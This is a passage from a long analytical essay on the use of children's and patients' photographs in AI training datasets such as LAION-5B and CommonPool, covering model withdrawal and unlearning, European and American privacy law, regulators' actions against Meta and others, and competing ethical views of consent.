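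Withdrawing the whole model avoids having to work out what it has stored. Thiel's report recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures, and ending their distribution wherever feasible. He told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of such models, and that most of the harm came from them and not from the dataset. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* names Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a model with abuse images in its training data, and says that hosting sites can reduce the risk by removing models that were trained on such material or can produce it.

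At the end of December 2023, Thiel knew of no platform that had removed a model because of his findings, and Runway left Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face until August 2024. Removing it did not affect the models that people had already built from it. A host that wanted to follow Thiel's recommendation fully would have to find every model on its platform that was built from version 1.5, and uploaders may not disclose that.

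A developer who is already planning to train a new model can leave the pictures out of its data with almost no extra work. Bogen and colleagues mention collecting removal requests and handling them together in periodic retraining. The new model then meets the strictest definition of unlearning for those pictures, provided the developer has found every copy and has not started from the old model. The pictures still influence the old model, which people may continue to use.

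### When removal helps the person shown

Removal after training most clearly benefits people whose picture or likeness a model can reproduce. If typing a patient's name brings up a photograph from a widely reprinted news story, the company can block the image at once, adjust the model, and leave every copy of the photograph out of the next model's training data. The patient can then repeat the prompt and see whether the picture still appears. Removal works best if the company controls the only copies of the model.

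Victims of sexual abuse have a reason to want a model retrained or withdrawn even if it cannot reproduce their images. Human Rights Watch reports that people have used tools trained on LAION data to make new explicit images of survivors whose abuse images were in LAION-5B. The organization does not establish whether those tools relied on the original training or on pictures that users added later. Either way, if a filter were used instead, people would still be using a model built partly from records of the abuse. Bogen and colleagues say that removing such material from a model may be necessary, though not sufficient, to prevent new abuse images.

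Most other people in these datasets are in Tom's position, with one or a few pictures that the model has probably not memorised. Lapine's two surgical photographs may not be memorised either, since nobody has shown that a model can reproduce them. Adjusting a model on such a person's behalf changes nothing that they could detect, and they may have to send in the picture again because the developer needs it for the removal. The adjustment is then mainly a record of good faith, and a company should not describe it to the family as erasure.

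Such a record can still have some value if it commits the company to something an auditor can check later. Deleting the stored file and excluding the picture from future training are better commitments than adjusting the old model, because an auditor can look for a file or a row in a dataset. They also address the complaint of someone who objects to the use of the picture, whether or not the model can reproduce it. They can't undo past training, and the company continues to profit from that training if it keeps selling the old model.

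## What the law says about reusing photographs for training

European data protection law still protects a photograph after publication. American privacy statutes generally exempt public information, so disputes there depend on what "public" means. A company that trains a model on a published photograph of someone could therefore break European law while complying with American law.

### Purpose limitation in Europe

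The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any information about an identifiable person, including a photograph of a recognisable face. Under its purpose limitation rule, anyone who collects such information must have a specific, stated purpose and may not later use it for an incompatible one. The rule still applies after a picture goes online. Hong and colleagues give the example of a photograph on a personal blog, which remains protected even though anyone can view it.

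The GDPR applies to LAION, a German organisation, and to organisations outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. European regulators used the regulation against Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs of Europeans for its face search engine. Hong and colleagues are less certain that it covers the academics who compiled CommonPool than that it covers a company selling a model in Europe.

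Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. Suppose Tom's school is in an EU country. In 2018 it posts a class photograph from a museum trip on its public website for parents to see. The caption gives the children's first names. In 2026 an AI company asks the school for its photographs to train an image generator.

| Factor | The museum photograph |
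|---|---|
| Link between the two purposes | None: one is to inform families, the other to build a product |
| Context and relationship | Children have to attend school, and families have no dealings with the AI company |
| Nature of the data | An ordinary picture, but of children, with names |
| Possible consequences | The model probably won't reproduce the picture, but the school can't recall the copies |
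| Safeguards | The school could remove the caption and blur the faces first |

The first two factors weigh heavily against the company, and the safeguards do not change either, so the school should conclude that the purposes are incompatible. Printing the same picture in a yearbook for the same families would probably be compatible. If the school had relied on the parents' consent to post the picture, it would normally have to ask them again before any new use, according to European regulators' guidance.

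AI companies rarely ask before using a picture. A crawler copies it from the website, and the company that uses it has never dealt with the school. Hong and colleagues hold that the compatibility test still applies, because any secondary use must fit the original context. On another reading, the test applies only to the school, and the company is collecting the picture anew for its own purpose. Even then, the company needs a legal basis, and many of the same facts make one harder to establish.

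### Legitimate interests and the weight given to children

A company can't get consent from everyone in a web-scale dataset, so it usually relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis under the GDPR. To use it, the company must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not override its own. The GDPR adds that a person's interests may override the company's "in particular" where that person is a child.

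Developing an image generator easily meets the first condition. The second is harder, because one photograph among billions makes no measurable difference to a model. The company has to argue that it needs the whole collection, and then explain why it could not have left out children or deleted their names. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about résumés, which a general image model hardly needs.

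The third condition depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Parents who agreed to a school web page in 2018 could not have foreseen image generators, and nobody told them when a crawler copied the page. Two facts favour the company: the page was open to everyone, and the risk that a model will reproduce this particular picture is small. Hong and colleagues say that the balance "may tip against" a developer. It probably does tip that way for a named child on a school website, unless the company made a serious effort to filter out such pictures or their captions.

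The GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, say that children need specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) also cites Article 8, which requires a parent to authorise the processing of a younger child's data. The age limit is 16, or as low as 13 in some countries. But Article 8 applies only when an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, so it does not cover a crawler that copies a school's website.

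A company that obtains data indirectly must normally inform the people concerned. If that would take disproportionate effort, it can instead publish a general notice, as LAION did, with an email address for removal requests. People also have a right to object, but Tom's parents can use it only if they suspect that his picture is in the dataset.

Legitimate interests are not enough to justify using information about health, religion or sexual orientation. A company needs a further justification, such as explicit consent or the fact that the person clearly made the information public. Lapine did not publish her surgical photographs, so the second justification would not apply. Biometric data is also in this protected group. The GDPR's recitals count a photograph as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that can uniquely identify a person, so Hong and colleagues go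 too far when they describe each face image as biometric data. Face recognition involves this kind of processing, but training an ordinary image generator usually does not.

### The research exemption

The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if researchers apply safeguards such as using no more personal data than they need. A university team could therefore reuse the museum photograph without passing the five-factor test. The team would still need a legal basis, and the children would keep most of their rights.

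The regulation's recitals describe research broadly enough to include privately funded work, so company laboratories are not automatically excluded. But Hong and colleagues think a company training a commercial product probably cannot use the research exemption. The exemption depends on what each user does with the data, so a developer that downloads a dataset from researchers has to justify its own use.

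A Hamburg court considered a related point in September 2024, when a photographer sued LAION for copying one of his pictures. It held that creating the dataset counted as scientific research, even though companies could also use it. The case concerned an exception in German copyright law, so it is only an analogy. The people shown in a photograph could still object under data protection law.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

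EU member states have agreed on a proposal that would make it easier to rely on legitimate interests, settling their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Under a new Article 88bis, companies could process personal data on this basis when they develop or run AI systems (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Developers often do so already, but the legality of this practice has been disputed.

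The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the change would make nearly any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including data about people who have never been customers of an AI company. It adds that the safeguards named in the text, such as the right to object, already exist. The second criticism is sound, but the first goes further than the wording Cornelißen describes. That wording still refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, which contains both the balancing test and the clause about children. If the change becomes law, courts will have to decide how much weight a child's interests still carry.

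White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states kept the GDPR's current definition of personal data. Recognisable faces would therefore remain covered. Cornelißen reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, so the existing rules still apply in December 2026.

### "Publicly available" information in California

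The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) also defines personal information broadly, but it excludes anything "publicly available". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) lists three ways information can qualify. The table applies them to the museum photograph, now assuming that the school is in California.

| Information is publicly available if | The museum photograph |
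|---|---|
| It comes lawfully from government records | Arguable, and only if the school is a public one |
| A business reasonably believes that the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made it public | Tom did not post it, and a school website is hardly mass media |
| Someone who received it from the person made it available, and the person had not restricted the audience | Depends on what the family told the school |

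The school's permission form matters because of the third row. If Tom's parents agreed only to show the picture to other families, the exemption should not apply. If the form did not mention an audience, a company could argue that the picture is exempt. In Europe, the parents' silence would not give the company permission.

California once had a rule closer to the European one. According to the committee's history, the 2018 version of the CCPA did not exempt data used for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it was publicly maintained. Lawmakers deleted that condition in 2019, and in 2020 voters approved an initiative that added the provisions in the second and third rows of the table. Hong and colleagues write that public data may still lose the exemption if a business uses it for a different purpose, but this describes the 2018 law better than the current one.

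Even if the museum photograph counts as personal information, the CCPA may not help Tom much. It gives people a right to have a business delete information it collected from them, but a crawler collected this picture from a school. The law also applies only to for-profit businesses, so it does not cover a non-profit such as LAION. Businesses need permission to sell the data of someone they know to be under 16, but training a model is not in itself a sale.

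### Can scraped data count as public?

Hong and colleagues argue that indiscriminate scraping cannot meet the "reasonable belief" standard, because a business that has not tried to find out whether people made their information public has no reasonable basis for believing they did. A crawler does not check whether the person in a picture posted it, whether they meant it for a small group, or whether it leaked, and nobody examines the billions of entries one by one.

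They want state attorneys general to bring cases on this ground. They also want legislatures to exclude scraped data from the exemption unless a company can show that the person clearly intended unrestricted reuse.

The original version of California's AB 1008, a 2024 bill, stated that information gathered by automated mass extraction was not publicly available. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), a coalition of industry groups objected that public information "does not suddenly become nonpublic" because of how someone accesses it. The coalition argued that the clause would violate the constitutional right to receive and share information. The bill's author agreed to remove the clause.

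If the law already excluded scraped data, the clause would have been unnecessary. That inference has limits, since lawmakers also drop clauses to get a bill passed, and the author may only have wanted to remove doubt. The Assembly committee reports that business groups also argued in 2026 that the law requires a reasonable belief, not perfect knowledge, because a business can't investigate how every piece of information became public years earlier.

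These replies are a good answer to the claim that scraping always rules out the exemption, but they do not show that a business has a reasonable belief about every picture it scrapes. A business may reasonably assume that the owner of a public account posted her own selfie. It has much less reason to assume that a patient published a surgical photograph or an eight-year-old his class picture. Anyone who now downloads CommonPool can also read that an audit found children's passports and hospital photographs in it.

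In June 2026 the Assembly committee took up SB 435, a bill to narrow the exemption. The bill would remove the words about a business's reasonable belief, so that the test would be whether the person or the media had actually made the information public. It would also delete the third row of the table. Supporters, including Consumer Reports, argued that this third category could cover almost anything a person tells anyone. Opponents replied that a business could then break the law because of facts it had no way of knowing. An earlier version failed in the same committee in 2025.

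According to the Senate committee, another California bill from 2024, AB 2877, would have required businesses to get affirmative authorisation before training AI on the data of anyone under 16. Even with authorisation, they would have had to de-identify and aggregate the data first.

### Oregon's consent rule for children's data

Oregon's privacy law treats all personal data about a child under 13 as sensitive and generally requires consent before a company uses sensitive data. Hong and colleagues conclude that this requirement still applies when a child's details are scraped from a public website, because the rule applies "regardless of source".

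Under Oregon's *ORS 646A.570*, data counts as sensitive only if it is "personal data". That definition excludes information available through government records or widely distributed media, and information that a company reasonably understood the person to have lawfully made public. A child's photograph in a newspaper may therefore fall outside the consent rule. The museum photograph is more likely to be covered, since the school posted it and not the child.

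A second gap is that when a company knows someone is a child, the Oregon law refers it to the federal children's privacy rules, which mainly concern information that children themselves provide online.

Oregon's definition of sensitive data also includes any past location accurate to within 1,750 feet. Some photograph files contain precise coordinates in their metadata, so an adult's holiday picture could be sensitive. But the definition of biometric data excludes photographs, so a face does not make a picture sensitive unless a company uses it to identify someone.

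Where a company does rely on consent, Oregon law (ORS 646A.578) requires it to stop processing the data within 15 days after the person withdraws it. This rule is easy to apply to a stored photograph, but it is much less clear what a company would have to do about a model it had already trained.

### The federal children's privacy rule

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13. It applies to online services aimed at children and to services whose operators know they are collecting data from children. Photographs count as personal information, and the operator must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting them.

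The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) updated the regulations under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025 and added facial templates to the list of personal information, according to Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025). They also prohibit services from keeping children's data indefinitely. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply (National Law Review, 2025).

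In its commentary on the COPPA Rule amendments, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote that disclosing a child's information to third parties to train AI is "not integral" to a website or online service, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). The service must therefore ask the parent for separate consent. For example, if a nine-year-old uploads a selfie to a drawing app, her father's agreement to let her use the app would not allow its owner to pass the selfie to an AI laboratory to train AI.

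This is the clearest American rule against treating one consent as permission for AI training, but it applies to few of the pictures in a web-scale dataset. The father gave his consent to a service that had collected the selfie from his daughter, whereas a crawler collects pictures of children from schools, news sites and family blogs, usually without any contact with the children. Hong and colleagues could not tell from CommonPool which pictures had originally come from a child. The passage about AI also concerns disclosure to other companies, so it does not directly settle whether the app's owner may use the selfie to train its own model.

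### Platforms that train on their users' pictures

Regulators have found it easier to deal with social media companies than with scrapers, because platforms can identify and notify their users. On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of non-compliance. The authority's preliminary objections were that Meta had relied on an inadequate legal basis, informed users poorly, made it hard to opt out and failed to protect children. Human Rights Watch had published its findings about Brazilian children in LAION-5B a few weeks earlier.

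The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users and simplify its opt-out. Meta also had to leave out data from the accounts of people under 18. This condition does not protect a six-year-old whose mother posts photographs of his birthday party from her own account.

Meta acknowledged the same gap in Australia that September. Its global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, told a Senate inquiry that the company had used Australian adults' public posts and photographs dating back to 2007. Meta excluded the accounts of people under 18. But when a senator asked about pictures of his children on his own public account, she confirmed that Meta would use them. Australians did not have the opt-out that Meta offered in Europe.

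European authorities have so far been more accepting. Meta paused its European plans in June 2024 at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. In May 2025 the commission allowed Meta to proceed after changes including clearer notices and an easier objection form. A German consumer organisation then asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, finding after a preliminary review that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. It took into account that the posts would include data about third parties and minors, but gave weight to the posts already being public, to users' ability to object or make them private, and to Meta's steps to remove direct identifiers.

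This decision gives scrapers only limited support, because Meta had told its users about its plans in advance and given them a way to refuse. People in LAION-5B received neither. The decision also protects children poorly, because in practice only the account holder can object. Tom's mother could have used Meta's form for her own posts, but not for a picture of Tom that his uncle had posted.

The Irish commission also opened an inquiry in April 2025 into the social network X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models. It opened another inquiry into X in February 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children.

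### Orders to delete a model

In the United States, the FTC has required companies not only to stop using data but also to destroy what they built with it. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition, used their pictures to develop face recognition technology, and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those pictures, the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to face recognition, and any models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs.

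The second case involved WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The US government alleged that the company had collected children's data without properly informing parents or getting their consent. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

This remedy avoids a problem that makes unlearning hard to enforce, because the FTC had to show only that the company had built the model with data it should not have had, not that the model had memorised any child's data or could reproduce it. The remedy also addresses the complaint that a company can keep profiting from a wrongful use after deleting the original files.

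The two orders show that a regulator can make a company it has identified remove such data retroactively from datasets and models, although Hong and colleagues write that no legal mechanism exists for this. A family cannot demand such an order itself. Both cases ended in settlements, so neither tested the FTC's power at trial. Both companies had also dealt directly with the people whose data they misused, whereas the developer of a model trained on LAION-5B made no promises to Tom. An order against that developer would not retrieve copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

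### When a model counts as anonymous

In Europe, the remedy depends partly on whether the trained model itself contains personal data. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* (Francis, Do and Gray, 2024) describes how regulators initially differed on this question. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical relationships. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view in 2023. Critics replied that some models can reproduce their training data, and compared the stored information to an encrypted file.

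The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. To count as anonymous, a model must pass two tests, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

- The likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training set from the model must be insignificant.
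- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not, must also be insignificant.

Stable Diffusion would have difficulty with both, because researchers have extracted near-copies of photographs of named people from it. That would not show that the model contains anything about Tom, whose picture it has probably not memorised.

The opinion says that regulators may respond to unlawful training with a fine, a restriction on use, or an order to delete the dataset or even the model. But if a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and the earlier breach does not by itself make that operation unlawful. A company could therefore be fined for training on the museum photograph and still keep using the model. Under the FTC's approach, it might also have to delete the model. The board excluded the compatibility of purposes from its opinion,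 which therefore does not settle whether a school's picture can be reused for training at all.

The surviving part of California's AB 1008, signed in September 2024, states that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) said this underscored what the CCPA already covered. Francis and colleagues point out that the wording refers to systems, not models, and that lawmakers seemed mainly concerned with outputs. A legislative analysis suggested that a company could meet a deletion request by filtering the system's outputs, which would hide the information without removing it.

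### Copyright rulings as analogies

In November 2025, two courts considered whether a model contains copies of its training data. Both cases concerned copyright, so they can apply to the debate about personal data only by analogy.

On 4 November, the High Court in London ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge disagreed, holding that a model that does not store or reproduce the works is not a copy of them. Getty later received permission to appeal.

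A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that storing them in a model's internal numbers counted as copying under German law. OpenAI could still appeal.

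The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts had different evidence. The Munich court had seen the model output the lyrics. The London judge treated Stable Diffusion as not storing the pictures, although *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports that researchers had extracted 109 training images from it. A court considering one of those 109 images might reach a different conclusion from one considering the model in general.

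The analogy with personal data is also imperfect because the two kinds of law protect different people. For the birthday picture, copyright probably protects Tom's uncle, while data protection law protects Tom. A model might also produce a recognisable new likeness of someone without copying any photograph, which could raise a data protection claim even if no photographer had a copyright claim.

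## Whether consent for one purpose should bind later training

European and American law differ on what a developer may do with a published photograph, and neither settles what a developer ought to do. Three photographs help to compare the main positions. The first and third are invented, and the second comes from Lapine's case.

- **Birthday picture:** In 2012 a father posts a picture of his daughter Ana's fifth birthday on a public blog. Ana is 19 in 2026.
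- **Clinical picture:** This is one of the surgeon's photographs of Lapine, which she had authorised for his private use only.
- **News picture:** A press photographer takes a picture of an injured ten-year-old boy as rescuers carry him out of a collapsed building. A newspaper prints it with his name. Nobody can find his parents to ask them.

### Public pictures as free to use

Companies that scrape the web usually defend themselves by saying the data was already public. *The Great Scrape*, by the privacy scholars Solove and Hartzog, cites this defence from Clearview AI, OpenAI and hiQ Labs, which scraped LinkedIn profiles. Some researchers reason the same way. *So-Fake* (2025), a dataset for testing software that detects faked pictures, includes real images taken from public social media posts without asking the people in them. The people recruited to label the images were asked for their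 consent. Anyone shown in a picture can have it removed, along with any fakes made from it.

This position has some merit, because anyone may look at a public picture and learn from it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes scraping as "simply machine-automated web browsing". Search engines could not work if they needed permission from every person in every picture. On this view, a developer may train on the birthday and news pictures. Training on Lapine's pictures is harder to justify, because nobody had the right to publish them. A rule that allowed training only on lawfully published pictures would exclude them, but a crawler can't tell them from pictures that a willing patient posted.

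Solove and Hartzog reply that "public" has several meanings. It can mean that many people know something, that an authority has opened a record to everyone, or only that the speaker does not consider the information private. A scraper who relies on the last meaning assumes what they have to prove, which is that the information is not private. Ana's picture was public only in the sense that a stranger could have opened the page.

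They also argue that automation makes scraping different from browsing, since nobody could copy billions of faces by hand. The US Supreme Court made a related point in 1989, when it found a privacy interest in the FBI's summaries of people's criminal records even though the underlying records were scattered through public files. The comparison fits a dataset better than a trained model, because a table of captions and links makes Ana's picture easier to find, whereas an image generator probably can't reproduce it.

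### Consent tied to its setting

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. She rejects the idea that information is either private or free to use. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) explains that such a norm specifies the person concerned, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions for passing it on. For example, patients accept that a doctor may consult a specialist, but would be dismayed if the doctor sold their details to a marketing company.

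| | Birthday picture | Clinical picture | News picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and intended recipient | Father to family and friends | Patient to surgeon | Newspaper to the public |
| Condition | For looking at | In confidence, for treatment | To inform people about a disaster |
| What training changes | Recipient and purpose | Recipient and purpose, after a breach of confidence | Purpose |

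Training on the birthday and clinical pictures clearly breaks the norms under which they were shared. The case of the news picture is less clear, because the newspaper meant it for everyone. A rule based only on consent gives little guidance here, since neither the boy nor his parents consented. Nissenbaum's approach is to ask why publication was acceptable. The public had an interest in learning about the disaster, and that reason does not extend to building an image generator.

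One difficulty is that expectations change. In *Posting photos of your children online just got a lot more complicated* (Irish Times, 2025), Carolan tells parents to think about who processes their pictures as well as who sees them. A father who posts a birthday picture in 2026 may well expect AI companies to use it. If expectations were all that mattered, companies could weaken the norm by scraping openly for long enough.

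Nissenbaum can answer that norms also depend on moral principles and on the purposes of the setting, so a common practice is not automatically acceptable. But this makes the theory less precise, because people who disagree about the value of image generators will also disagree about whether the use is appropriate. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticizes the theory, cites a review that found "no dissenters" among scientists who discuss it. They may agree partly because people can accept the theory and still apply it differently.

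### Duties for those who collect

Neither Nissenbaum nor Solove and Hartzog conclude that developers should send everyone a consent form. Nissenbaum describes a "transparency paradox" in which a notice that explains every use is too long for people to read, while a short one omits the details that matter. Solove and Hartzog consider most privacy consent fictional, and warn that a website could get its users to click a button and then sell their data; in Ana's case, her father would have clicked the button.

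They would allow mass scraping of personal data only when it serves the public interest, and they propose four principles:

- The use must not create an unreasonable risk of harm.
- Its benefits to other people must outweigh the risks and at least match the scraper's own gain.
- The process for deciding which uses are legitimate must be fair, open and representative.
- Scraped data should normally keep the same legal protection as other personal data.

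A company could still profit from training on such pictures, but a more convenient product would not be reason enough to use them. It would therefore be hard to justify training a general image generator on Ana's picture. Research into Lapine's rare condition could bring real benefits, but the researchers could find patients through clinics and ask them for consent. The news picture might be acceptable as training data for software that helps rescuers find injured people. The answer depends on what the developer is building, and the curators of a link index don't know that when they release the index.

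Somebody also has to judge the public interest. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which randomly chosen people who reflect the affected population hear evidence and decide whether to consent on everyone's behalf. An assembly could consider the reuse of old pictures and set conditions for it. The paper describes this design but does not test it. A majority could approve a use that Ana strongly opposed, and adults would still be deciding for young children. An assembly would be better suited to setting general limits, such as a ban on clinical pictures, with each person still free to refuse.

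### What open datasets can justify

The audits support LAION's argument for open data, since Lapine found her photographs only because the dataset was searchable. If a company had scraped them for a private collection, she would probably never have known.

This is a good reason to let auditors examine training data, but not to let every developer train on Lapine's face or Ana's birthday, because an archive with controlled access could serve most auditors. Researchers who study how models depict disasters could use the news picture through the same kind of archive. Any consent rule would also have to apply to closed datasets, because otherwise developers could avoid it by keeping their data secret.

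### What a parent can agree to

Parents make decisions for young children because the children can't yet make them. Canada's federal privacy law goes by the child's maturity and understanding instead of a fixed age limit like Europe's, as Addae and colleagues explain. A twelve-year-old might understand what it means to put her picture on a blog without understanding how a company could use it to train a model.

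Parental authority exists mainly for the child's benefit, which limits what a parent can reasonably agree to. Whelan (2026), in *Health Sharenting and a Child’s Right to Privacy*, describes an eight-year-old girl with an eating disorder whose mother filmed her trying new foods, at first to show her doctor and therapist. The mother then opened an Instagram account for family and friends, and strangers soon followed it. Messages from other people with the disorder helped the girl feel less alone, but that does not make every later audience acceptable, and the videos may still be online when she is an adult. Whelan proposes a "presumption of privacy" between parent and child. Under it, a parent would need a good reason to publish a child's health information.

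In 2012, Ana's father could have agreed at most to the kind of use that a parent could then have imagined, such as a relative printing the picture. European law requires consent to be specific and informed, and he couldn't have been informed about image generators that did not exist. People do accept unknown consequences when they publish something about themselves, and it would be odd to call an author's consent to publication invalid because she couldn't predict every reader. But Ana's father was accepting that risk for his daughter rather than for himself.

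Whether the father's consent lapses when Ana turns 18 depends on what he agreed to. Consent to a childhood operation can't lapse, because the operation is over, but each new download of a dataset and each new training run is a further use of her picture. Ana could have decided about those uses herself from 2025 onwards, so her father's permission should no longer be enough. She may be happy for the picture to stay on his blog and still object to its use in training.

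The Irish Times' *‘As a parent, I’m terrified of AI’* (2026) reports that the first generation whose parents posted their pictures online are now adults and speaking out about how they feel. France has given children explicit rights over their own image, according to Carolan.

### How medical research handles later uses

Medical researchers have a similar problem with stored blood and tissue, which can be useful in studies that nobody had planned when the donor gave the sample. Many therefore ask for broad consent, in which the donor agrees to a described range of future research. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 adults this way and decides which researchers may use their data. In the United States, if someone refuses broad consent, an ethics board can't legally waive the need for consent later to store or use that person's identifiable samples.

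Broad wording can still mislead people. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona, gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. The consent form referred more generally to behavioural and medical disorders, and researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. In 2010, Arizona State University agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the blood.

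If an American medical study still uses identifiable data when a child participant reaches adulthood, the researchers must normally ask for that person's own consent or get an ethics board to waive it. If Ana had joined such a study at five, someone would probably have had to contact her in 2025. Participants can also withdraw, which stops new uses of their data but doesn't undo completed analyses. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to leave a person's picture out of all future training.

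Nissenbaum thinks patients sign medical consent forms because they trust the training, licensing and oversight behind them, and she doubts that understanding the forms is what makes consent work. On the web, she argues, a consent agreement has to "carry the entire weight of expectation". Broad consent to AI training would need support similar to medicine's, including a committee to review uses and a record of everyone who holds the data, neither of which LAION-5B had.

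American research rules largely exempt studies of publicly available information, so they would have done little to protect Ana once her picture was on the blog. They are more useful as a model for hospitals, schools and archives that still control the pictures they hold.

### What website owners signal

If developers can't ask everyone, they might at least look for signs that someone has refused. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) searched CommonPool for such signs in individual images and on the websites that host them. The team took the standard samples of 12.8 million and 128 million entries, kept those with English captions, and could download 4.8 million and 47.7 million images, respectively.

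For individual images, the team looked for copyright notices in three places. These are the results for the smaller sample:

| Where the notice was | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 10,585 | 0.22% |
| Text inside the picture | 4,307 | 0.09% |
| Copyright field in the file's metadata | 108,951 | 2.27% |
| Any of the three | 123,096 | 2.56% |

The three counts add up to 123,843, only 747 more than the combined total, so very few images had a notice in more than one place. A developer who searched only captions would have found about 9% of the marked images. The larger sample had almost the same overall share, 2.55%, and the team estimates that about 122 million English entries in all of CommonPool have a notice.

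Watermarks are more common but harder for software to find. The team looked at 955 random images and found watermarks on 106, or 11% (95% interval: 9% to 13%). The best of four detection programs found 59% of the watermarked images, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark. Detectors that did well on a standard test set often mistook ordinary text in web images for watermarks.

For websites, the team read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most images, which account for about 45% of the English sample. Around 60% of the images from these domains came from those whose terms prohibit scraping, or roughly a quarter of all the English images, before counting any restrictions on smaller sites. Most of these terms prohibit scraping in general, and only 3.2% of the images came from domains that also rule out AI use.

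The team also collected the robots.txt files for these domains. Each file can give different instructions to different crawlers.

| Crawler | Images from sites that name it | Share from sites that block it completely |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPTBot | 578,498 | 93.1% |
| Common Crawl's CCBot | 353,324 | 88.8% |
| ByteDance's Bytespider | 301,344 | 87.0% |
| Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 224,200 | Almost 100% |
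| Google's image search crawler | 224,268 | 0% |

Many site owners therefore accept image search but refuse AI crawlers, which limits the purposes for which images on their sites may be used. A few large hosts could account for much of this pattern, since the table counts images, not sites. The refusals also do little to stop CommonPool users from downloading the images, because the download script ignores robots.txt.

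These signals do not come from the people in the pictures. The team treats whoever put an image on a web page as its owner, because it can't trace the actual owner. Often it can't identify even that person, because CommonPool records the address of the image file but not of the page that displayed it. Nearly half of the images from the top 50 domains came from content delivery networks or website hosts, whose terms don't show what the person who posted the image wanted. Amazon's cloud storage terms, for example, don't reflect the wishes of a blogger who stored a picture there.

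Site owners also have their own reasons for blocking crawlers. The newspaper with the picture of the injured boy might block GPTBot because it hopes to sell its archive to an AI company. The block would protect him until the newspaper made a deal. Ana's father may use a blogging service that allows every crawler, though neither he nor Ana chose that setting. Developers should therefore exclude a picture if the site owner refuses crawling, but they can't treat the owner's permission as consent from the person shown.

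Lee and colleagues recommend that future datasets include page addresses so that people can check each page's terms. This would make audits easier, but it would also let anyone with the table find a family's blog. Curators could give the addresses only to auditors.

### What people and parents accept

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 212 members of the public and 76 people who work on AI. Of the public respondents, 90% opposed companies training on public data without explicit consent and 4% were in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of the AI practitioners.

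The researchers recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange site, so the 90% may not apply to the general population. Most practitioners were still opposed, even though they have more to gain from easy access to data. The paper asks mainly about copyright holders, so the answers may reflect opinions about artists and writers more than about children in photographs.

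Parents share many pictures of their children but usually intend them for a limited audience. *DPC & CNIL Sharenting Research* (O'Leary and Marechal, 2026), conducted for the Irish and French data protection authorities, surveyed 1,028 parents in Ireland and 1,019 in France who use online platforms. About three in four shared content about their children, most often on WhatsApp, and most restricted it to people they knew. Parents did not consistently ask the child first, especially if they posted often. Those who considered themselves influencers posted more publicly and were more likely to regret something they had shared.

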